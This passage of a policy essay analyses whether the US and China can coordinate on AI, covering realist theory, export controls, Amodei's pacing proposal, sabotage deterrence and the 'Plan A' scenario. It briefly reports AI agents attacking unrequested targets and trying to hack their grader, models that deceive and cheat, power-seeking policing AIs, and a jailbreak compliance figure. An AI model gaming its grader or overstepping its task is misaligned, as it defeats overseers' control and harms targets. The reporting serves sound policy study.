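| 55% | 0.35 | 4.15 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 1.90 | 4 |

B can accept the small shift in power but not the large one. With the large shift, B fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, even if A never attacked. The harm from fighting can still prevent a war if it is great enough. With these numbers, B would give in if the harm to it exceeded 4, and nuclear weapons might make it that great.

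*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to superintelligence. A country that gained a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier promise, and nobody could punish it. The essay puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage at more than 50%. That figure is one person's guess, but the argument only requires rival governments to consider such an advantage a serious possibility. They would then have little reason to rely on an American or Chinese promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, even a sincere one.

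Concessions can cause the same trouble when states bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Advanced chips and a lead of several months in AI are also sources of power, so a country that gave them up to get an agreement would be less able to insist that the other side kept it.

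Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, because cheaters can expect to be punished later. Fearon compares states that fear a surprise attack to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which repetition doesn't help, because the victim wouldn't survive to retaliate. If both governments instead rank joint restraint first, they are in a stag hunt, which Fearon thinks they could probably solve by talking. The realist case is much weaker in that situation.

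He also suggests that a rising state can give away some of its new strength so that others have less reason to attack it. European powers sometimes did this by letting their rivals gain territory too. States can also bargain over a source of power without going to war if they can divide it into steps small enough that no single step causes a jump in anyone's chances of winning. For AI, that would favour matched, gradual concessions, perhaps over chips or access to models. The approach would fail if AI capability jumped suddenly, as it would in the view of people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly soon.

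### What institutions add

In his article, Mearsheimer mainly disputes the idea that international institutions keep the peace. He thinks they reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. NATO helped prevent a third world war, for example, but he sees it as basically an American tool for managing power. By the same reasoning, a UN agency for AI would have only the authority that Washington and Beijing chose to give it, and they could withdraw it.

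Keohane and Martin reply that states would hardly spend so much on institutions that made no difference. They also point out that Mearsheimer expected in 1990 that NATO and the European Community would weaken after the Cold War, but both were admitting new members five years later. Ruggie (1995) adds that American leaders after 1945 deliberately built institutions despite realists' repeated objections.

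Keohane and Martin mainly argue that institutions can help states by giving them information. Realists expect states to plan for the worst because they don't know what others are doing, so better information should let them plan for something less bad. Institutions can also help governments choose among possible agreements and reassure them that the gains are even. For AI, an inspectorate with no power to give orders might still be useful, because it could tell each side what the other was building.

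Keohane and Martin's evidence shows that institutions can matter, but most of it comes from cases easier than controlling AI. Rules on tank design greatly reduced the oil that tankers deliberately discharged at sea. During the Falklands War, European governments kept up sanctions against Argentina partly because the European Community had linked the issue to disputes over its budget. Neither case involved great powers limiting something that might decide which of them was stronger. Keohane and Martin also accept that states cooperate only when they have important interests in common. Avoiding a loss of control over AI is such an interest, if governments believe that the danger is real.

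### Cooperation as a form of self-help

Charles Glaser drew the opposite conclusion from realist premises. *Realists as Optimists* (1994) agrees that states must look after their own security without a higher authority, but denies that competition is always the best way to do so. Glaser later cited the paper as a statement of defensive realism. He argues that arms races are also risky, because a state can lose the race or frighten its rival into becoming more dangerous. A sensible government should therefore compare the risk that its rival will cheat on an agreement with the risk of having no agreement.

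Suppose a government thinks it has a 30% chance of losing an AI race, and that racing brings a further 10% chance that somebody loses control of the technology. An agreement would be safer even with a 20% chance that the rival cheats successfully, and the government can conclude this without trusting anyone. But a government that puts its chance of losing at 5%, and doesn't take loss of control seriously, would rather race.

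In *Fear Factor*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Glaser (2024) writes that the right policy also depends on what kind of rival a state faces. Deterrence is the usual answer to a greedy rival, but threats may make an insecure one more dangerous. Americans who argue for winning the AI race generally assume that China is greedy. If China is mainly insecure, speeding up the American programme could lead China to build the rival programme that the United States had hoped to beat.

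Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, accepts that the world would be more peaceful if nearly every state followed Glaser's advice, but doubts that the world could reach that point. Great powers have often acted recklessly, as Germany and Japan did before the wars that ruined them. The first state to follow Glaser's advice would be surrounded by states that did not. Its safest course might be to become much stronger than all of them, and even to consider attacking a rising rival before it became dangerous.

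This is a serious objection to unilateral safety, but a weaker one to limits that a state keeps only while its rival does. Mearsheimer also assumes that a state controls the power it acquires, which is true of tanks but might not be true of superintelligence. A large lead could protect a country from a reckless rival and still leave it in danger from its own AI.

Legro and Moravcsik (1999) argue that defensive realists have stretched realism until it no longer has a distinct core. They may be right that such work should not be called realism, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty would care only whether Glaser had compared the risks correctly.

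### The argument in 2026

Current versions of the case rely less on theory and more on the condition of governments and institutions. Chatham House, a London research institute, concluded in 2026 that cooperation on AI had become "near impossible", for four reasons:

- **Deadlock.** The United States sees no reason to constrain its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it wants to. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods.
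- **Weak institutions.** The UN cannot overrule its members on technology, and because it works by consensus, it tends to settle for whatever the least willing member will accept. The United States has meanwhile left several international organisations, including the World Health Organization.
- **Private power.** Companies make the most important decisions about AI and know far more than their regulators. The largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.
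- **No shared facts.** Governments cannot agree on limits if they disagree about what AI can do and whose evidence to trust.

Deadlock is the realist part of this diagnosis, but Chatham House considers it a barrier "under current conditions", not a permanent feature of world politics. The other three barriers are weaknesses that governments could fix, for instance by paying for better regulators or sharing their test results. China's objection to inspections applies only to agreements that require inspectors to see model weights. The report describes AI as a peripheral concern to decision-makers, which looks less true since the United States and China agreed to set up an AI hotline in September.

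Chatham House thinks lasting rules may emerge only in a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating. Waltz's realist argument suggests that even then, governments would see the need for such rules but be unable to meet it.

Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists five obstacles to pausing AI development, four of which he takes from Anthropic's own analysis. The inspection systems behind treaties such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles took decades to build, and there is less time for AI. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued might take the lead. Checks would have to cover every serious developer in the world, as well as the chip industry, because the supply of computing power would largely determine how fast AI advanced.

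The dependence on chips could also make control easier, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture, and inspectors could watch a few factories more easily than thousands of programmers. Goldstein's fifth obstacle is China, which Anthropic had left out. He thinks Beijing has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. Grieco's theory would predict this, but Chinese officials could make the same accusation about an American proposal to freeze AI at its present level. Despite these obstacles, Goldstein thinks a collective effort is worth trying.

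Opponents of a moratorium often argue that the winner of the race will gain an advantage nobody else can match, so stopping means risking defeat. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the term "AGI realism" for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in early 2025 that restricting chip sales to China might leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models, at least for a time, and that they might turn this into a lasting lead.

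Critics of AGI realism say it overstates what technology can achieve. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority in Afghanistan, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. However, America never used its full strength there, and few people think superintelligence would be an ordinary advantage. The critics' better argument is that a bid for American dominance would give China strong reasons to speed up, conceal its work or look for allies. Realists in particular should expect China to respond this way. Critics also argue that governments choose which technologies to treat as threats. Nuclear-armed states gradually came to regard using the bomb as almost unthinkable, and they could likewise treat some uses of AI as dangerous without treating all progress as a contest.

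### How far the argument reaches

These arguments are strongest against a global body. A great power would have to trust others with its security, and a state with a decisive lead could still ignore the body. On realist premises, it is hard to see why a great power would agree to this.

Reciprocal limits are still a form of self-help, because each state monitors the others itself and can resume racing if it finds cheating. Mearsheimer himself accepts that rivals can make deals that roughly reflect their relative power and address the fear of cheating, and he cites Cold War arms control agreements as examples.

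Both conditions are harder to meet for AI because states cannot count it as they count missiles. Inspections may also reveal too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that in arms control generally, the access needed to catch cheating can make a state less secure by exposing its secrets. These problems are reasons to doubt a particular agreement, but they don't show that great powers can never limit AI together.

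Fearon's point about shifting power is the realist argument that counts against even a modest cap, and it shares a premise with the case for coordination, that a small lead in AI could be decisive. If that is true, developers have more reason to skip precautions and an agreement is more urgent, but a country that secretly broke the agreement would also gain more.

Fearon's analysis of surprise attack shows how quickly this can remove any room for a deal. Suppose A would win a conflict with probability *f* if it moved first and *s* if B did, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A will keep to an agreement only if its share is at least *f* − 0.1, and B only if A's share is at most *s* + 0.1. Now let "moving first" mean secretly breaking a cap on AI:

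| | A's chance if it breaks out first | A's chance if B does | Shares for A that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout helps a little | 55% | 45% | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Breakout helps a lot | 70% | 30% | None |

In the second case, both sides still prefer some agreements to a conflict, but neither can rely on the other to keep them. Early detection would help by narrowing the gap between the two chances, and a shared fear of losing control would help by making the prize worth less.

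Waiting is risky for the same reason. If AI grows more decisive each year, a cap will be easiest to keep before most governments feel they need one. The crisis that Chatham House expects to unite them might come after secret cheating has become too tempting.

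## Strategies that need no global authority

A government that doesn't expect a world authority on AI still has its own laws, chips, spies and bargaining power. People who accept much of the realist case have proposed ways to reduce the risk using only these. None of their strategies requires a great power to obey an outside body, though some require it to make a deal with its main rival.

### Keeping a lead and spending part of it

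Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an early version of this strategy in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a comfortable American lead would leave room for error, because the leader could use part of that lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage.

Dario Amodei gave figures for this idea in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate, which would leave "no options".

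The arithmetic is easy if the rival keeps advancing at its usual speed. Each month that the leader stops costs it a month of lead, and each month at half speed costs it half a month:

| Lead at the start | Lead after a six-month pause | Time at half speed before the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 48 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 14 months |
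| 4 months | None: the rival is 2 months ahead | 8 months |

Epoch AI measured an average American lead of seven months for 2023 to 2025. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of it, and nobody can measure a lead precisely enough to rely on the remaining month. Amodei gave six months only as an illustration, and the time that safety work needs depends on the problem, not on the size of the lead.

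A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei thinks the United States will need to do some of both, but speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he puts more hope in export controls. These controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China.

The controls began in 2022 with limits on a chip's computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then sold China the H800, a version with slower links. Engineers found ways to train models on it anyway, and in 2023 the US government restricted the H800 too. Amodei expected the controls to stop Chinese firms from getting a million chips, though not to stop a company like DeepSeek from getting tens of thousands. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to smuggle.

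Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead and set a target of a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028. Chhabra (2025) made the same case to Congress for Anthropic, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. The company cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

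Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones partly by getting around the export controls. Federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which the controls don't prevent because they cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Anthropic wants the government to close all three routes, which would help its own business as well as the United States.

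The strategy's great advantage is that the United States can pursue it without China's consent. Anthropic adds that it matters who leads, because Chinese developers publish less about safety. In 2025 only three of the 13 top Chinese labs published any safety test results. When testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%.

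But an overwhelming American lead could alarm China. Bauschard (2026), in a critique of Amodei titled *The Race to What?*, points out that Chinese leaders might think their time to act was running out. He cites a warning that they could then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. This is Fearon's problem of shifting power, and a jump from a seven-month lead to a two-year lead would make it worse. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, similarly warns that the American approach could trigger a conflict and upend progress towards a global safety framework.

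Another weakness is that the lead is national, but individual companies would have to use it by slowing down. Anthropic may be many months ahead of its Chinese rivals, but its lead over OpenAI and Google is much smaller. If it paused alone for six months, they would overtake it long before any Chinese company caught up. The strategy therefore needs a way to slow all the American developers together.

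### Slowing down at home first

Amodei told ChinaTalk that American companies can be coordinated without a global authority, since they all have to obey the same laws. In 2025, though, he also accepted the usual argument against using those laws to slow AI, that China would jump ahead. By September 2026 he had decided that American companies must slow down anyway.

Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

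He proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check how it trains its models as well as the finished products, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this kind raise legal problems.
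3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still calls a pause, as opposed to pacing, "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He also wants Washington to seek coordination with China while keeping the chip controls.

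Amodei's best argument is that extra time is more useful now. When people first called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

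According to Bauschard, Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. The present lead of several months is far too short to allow a delay of a year or two, and even the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic is aiming for would leave little or no margin. If Amodei is right about both the delay needed and this limit, American companies cannot get enough time by slowing down on their own. Coordination with China looks like the last and hardest step in his plan, but the plan probably depends on it.

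This conclusion changes if Chinese progress slows when American progress does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes it would. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that Chinese developers get many of their ideas from American ones through published work, leaks, distillation and probably spying.

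If American progress runs at a fraction *a* of its usual speed for *T* months while Chinese progress runs at a fraction *c* of its own, the American lead shrinks by *T*(*c* − *a*) months. A year of American progress at half speed shortens the lead by six months if China keeps its usual pace, but by only three if China slows by a quarter.

Kokotajlo tentatively suggests starting with a simple legal limit on how much of their computing power leading companies can use for research and training. He says they now use perhaps half, and the law could limit that to 20%, leaving the rest to serve customers. This would cut the computing power for research by 60%, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50%. Officials could enforce the rule without much expertise, and customers would probably pay less.

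His argument is in tension with Anthropic's plan to stop distillation. If American companies kept their methods to themselves, China would fall further behind, but its progress would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal, which makes an industry-wide agreement easier to imagine but won't reassure people who share Karpf's concern. Legislation would partly address that concern, because inspectors whom a company is legally required to admit are in a stronger position than evaluators it lets in voluntarily.

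### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A state that can't persuade its rival to slow down might force it to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

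*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up in such a system by default. Sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a rival's models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip factories. States have used sabotage in similar ways before. The United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear programme, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's.

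Deterrence by sabotage appeals to realists because it needs no trust, treaty or common authority. Each state acts on its own fear of losing the race, and the threat of sabotage might be enough to keep everyone from moving too fast. It also gives a lagging state an alternative to racing harder.

The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it in time. Suppose a state would gain *G* from a successful dash to superintelligence and lose *S* if its rival disabled the project. If the rival succeeds in doing so with probability *q*, the dash is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qS*. The state is better off not trying only if

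*q* > *G*/(*G* + *S*)

If the prize is worth twice the loss, the rival's sabotage must succeed more than two thirds of the time; if it is worth nine times the loss, more than 90% of the time. The more decisive a state expects superintelligence to be, the more reliable the sabotage has to be. That reliability is hard to achieve because satellite images can show a data centre but not the work inside it. Governments would also have to agree roughly on where ordinary product development ends and a bid for dominance begins.

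The threat could also start the war it is meant to prevent, because the United States or China could retaliate in ways that Iran and Nazi Germany could not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), worry about nuclear escalation and expect deterrence to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will keep changing what each side can do. But they think an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which is worse. They also warn that states might build AI systems that police rivals and strongly favour their own side, and that such systems could be more inclined to seek power for themselves.

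### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposed making the threat of destruction part of an agreement. In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

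Under Plan A, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that they could find about 98.5% of existing chips. The chips go into data centres that both sides audit, companies publish their research, and rapid AI self-improvement is forbidden. The two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, under close guard, before anyone builds superintelligence.

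Chips keep accumulating in the meantime, so a race that restarted in the 2030s would go much faster than one today. Plan A therefore gives each country the means to destroy the other's new data centres. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China might build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received codes from the rival country. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction. He hopes that destroying data centres in third countries would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in Virginia.

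The plan needs no global regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies, and it allows for some cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo has a good answer to people who think it would take far less time. If a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant data centres could presumably do it in months, so the present would be even more dangerous than he fears. This is a reason to reach a deal sooner, but it doesn't make cheating any easier to prevent.

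Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is sympathetic to the plan but finds a serious flaw in it. Under Plan A, the world's AI computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year when the deal began would therefore take about two weeks in 2033. By 2040 it would take less than a day, so inspectors who needed several days to notice a violation would be too late.

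Even detecting a violation quickly might not be enough, because a state that destroyed the violator's data centres would probably lose its own in retaliation. Fear of retaliation keeps states from attacking in the nuclear standoff, but here it would discourage them from punishing violations, which Plan A needs them to do.

China would have another reason to hold back. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much as the United States if both sides destroyed everything except the old chips they had kept in storage. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but it would require trusting AI with a decision that could start a war.

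Its more practical suggestion is to freeze the number of chips and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, the result would be less explosive. Governments could also add chips later, but they would be unlikely to agree to destroy valuable chips they already had. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that AI that improves this way may be harder to understand.

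The plan is also vague about politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it has no decision procedures. Somebody has to decide how fast the ceiling rises. If the two governments disagree, they must either let the deal stall or give a joint body some power to decide, and that body begins to look like the global authority that Plan A was supposed to avoid. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with the American government suddenly gaining Chinese-style command over industry and China gaining American-style openness to audits.

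### What China would get

Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and algorithms. This makes the plan easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington. Forethought would prefer a version that did more to preserve the current balance, because it worries that China would be much better placed to win a new race if the deal collapsed.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China to win a mutual deal. Pressure works best for this if Washington is willing to ease it in return for concessions. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep chip controls in place while seeking coordination, which gives China less reason to agree.

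Kokotajlo thinks the chip export controls have probably made cooperation less likely. Smuggling is a particular problem because even the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in the country are. It could sincerely want an agreement and still be unable to prove that it had no secret project. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

### Other countries and downloadable models

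A deal between the United States and China might work at first and then fail as other countries caught up. If they froze their models at some level of capability, they would have about three years to bring in a country that was three years behind.

Chips give the United States and China their best means of persuading other countries to accept an agreement. Alexander thinks that those countries' consent isn't strictly necessary, since the companies and factories that make AI chips are all in the United States, China or states that depend on them. He may be underestimating the dependent states' bargaining power. Anthropic's list of companies behind the American chip lead includes TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. The governments of those countries could demand a lot in return for helping to enforce an agreement they hadn't written.

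Kokotajlo takes them more seriously. He thinks the deal couldn't stay between two countries. He would have the two consult others from the start and bring in most major countries within a year or two. In the scenario, those countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to advanced AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

But successfully spreading AI could upset the balance of threats. Forethought imagines that Europe reaches the frontier and puts some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then disable all of Europe's computing power by itself. The United States would have to trust China to help stop a European violation, and it could not stop one that Europe and China committed together.

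No agreement can recall models once they are released for download, but an agreement to limit chips would still restrict what people could do with these models. Making a downloaded model much better, or running a huge number of copies, would take a great deal of computing power. The agreement would not stop smaller harms, such as a criminal removing a model's safeguards and using it to hack.

The two governments would have to stop their companies from publishing the parameters of new models near the ceiling. Plan A makes training methods public but keeps the parameters private so that nobody can remove the safeguards. Chinese companies would have to stop releasing their best models openly, though Anthropic reports that they are already moving in that direction.

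The limit on chips would also weaken as training became cheaper, so Rendall and colleagues thought an agreement might only gain time. Alexander concludes that a deal has a decade or two to achieve its purpose.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. Existing AI applications would stay available. Restricting research should make the agreement last longer by slowing the improvements in algorithms that help make training cheaper, but governments would also have to police ideas as well as machines.

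### Preparing the options in advance

Most of these strategies depend on tools and knowledge that governments don't yet have. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, responded to the AI employees' July statement with 23 measures that the United States could take before deciding whether to slow down.

IFP defines pacing as a conditional rule. The government would identify dangerous kinds of automated AI research and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and chips to other work, such as serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

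To help the government see what is happening in AI, IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and better intelligence on AI development abroad. It also proposes a consortium to develop verification tools and build one data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It wants the government to tighten chip controls to extend the American lead, and to use the official dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare for verification. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, had likewise urged the two governments to use their September talks to begin discussing the speed of AI development, without expecting a treaty.

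The best reason to prepare is that nobody knows how soon the tools will be needed. A simple METR forecast cited by IFP predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation by 2028. Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models suggested that progress had sped up, but Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP chose measures that should be cheap or useful even if the danger turns out to be small, so people who disagree about the forecasts could still support them.

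A government could adopt all 23 and still refuse to slow down when the time came. IFP also leaves the thresholds to later analysis, so companies could cross them before officials decided where to set them.

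## What a state loses by putting safety first

The case for coordination assumes that a careful developer falls behind a careless one. But a state loses little by being careful if precautions take little time or money, if its lead is large, or if coming second is bearable. In any of these cases, it can be careful without waiting for anyone's agreement.

### The price of testing

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the main American safety bills. The bills would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on annual budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a big company would spend $25 million on the same work. He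 guesses that training GPT-6 will cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and that 1% of training costs was more realistic. He adds another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which safety advocates will probably ask for next.

Alexander thought the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. Adding 2% to the cost of each training run would cut that advantage to about 9.8 times. He also reckons that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which gives a rough way to convert money into time. If a precaution raises the cost of training by a fraction *c*, the time lost is log₁₀(1 + *c*) multiplied by 12 to 24 months:

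| Added to training costs | Computing advantage left | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

The bottom row is the worst case Alexander considers, in which his estimate is ten times too low and ten such measures add up. A loss that large would matter in a close race.

The time that testing takes is a harder problem than the money, though, because a richer company can't finish a month of testing any sooner. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, guesses that American labs' more thorough testing could delay their models by about a month compared with Chinese ones. Nobody has measured this delay, but a month would be far longer than the few days in the top row of the table.

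Other precautions probably lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that security which stops an AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also keeps Chinese spies out, and that chips which report their location are harder to smuggle. Measures against distillation already seem to have slowed the Chinese company Z.ai, which missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous source who partly blames better safeguards against distillation for the delay.

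A state could lose more ground in the AI race by regulating the organisations that use AI than by regulating the companies that build it. A 2024 Colorado law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to check every year whether the AI discriminates. Alexander thinks China accepts slightly worse models and hopes to win by using them in more places. If he is right, a law that discourages thousands of American organisations from using AI hurts the United States in the race more than one that makes a few huge companies run tests.

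A quick test can also lead to a long delay. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that learning a system is dangerous does a developer little good if it can't then hold back. The total delay from a test therefore includes any time spent acting on the result. Suppose a test takes five days and has a 20% chance of finding a problem that takes 90 days to fix. The expected delay is 5 + 0.2 × 90 = 23 days, 18 of which come from the possible fix.

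### Holding back a model

The clearest case in 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees could use the model by February 24, but on April 7 the company released it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The public got Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same strength, on June 9. That was 15 weeks after employees got access to Mythos Preview and nine weeks after the restricted release.

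No one knows how many sales Anthropic lost, but it seems to have kept its technical lead over China. In mid-July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model. From early results, scaling01 estimated its score at about 156 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 161 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was by then more than three months old.

The delay did so little damage partly because Anthropic's own researchers had the model throughout. A company that keeps a model from the public can still use it to build the next one, and it gives rivals less to copy. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes what followed OpenAI's September 2024 release of o1, its first model trained to reason at length. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

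The longer Anthropic withheld its models, the more revenue it would lose to OpenAI and Google, and it needs that revenue to buy computing power. A government can reduce this problem by restricting all its companies at once. Some of the restraint in 2026 may have come from the government. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were both withholding stronger models because it was unclear whether they could legally release them.

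A developer loses much more by halting a line of research than by delaying a release, because it gives up the progress itself. Supporters of racing add that halting does little for safety, since researchers need stronger models to learn how to align them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is partly true. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

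### How big the lead is

Alexander's tenfold figure dates from late 2025 and compares the two countries' total stocks of computing power. He also reports projections by the Institute for Progress for 2026, which depend heavily on policy. The United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. On November 19, 2026, a new American rule also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

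The lead in models is smaller, and its size depends on the method:

| Date | Chinese model | Measure | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

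The figures for DeepSeek come from CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, and those for Kimi from scaling01's calculations. Kimi's two results differ because the indexes score models differently. In July, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi is strong at coding. Epoch AI's index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a model gets more credit for solving problems that others can't. Kimi did badly on that index's hardest mathematics problems. The British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found Kimi well behind the best models at hacking.

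Private tests tend to show a wider gap than public ones, perhaps because developers can train for tests they have seen. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93% on a public set of graduate science questions, but 42% and 80% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with downloadable models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

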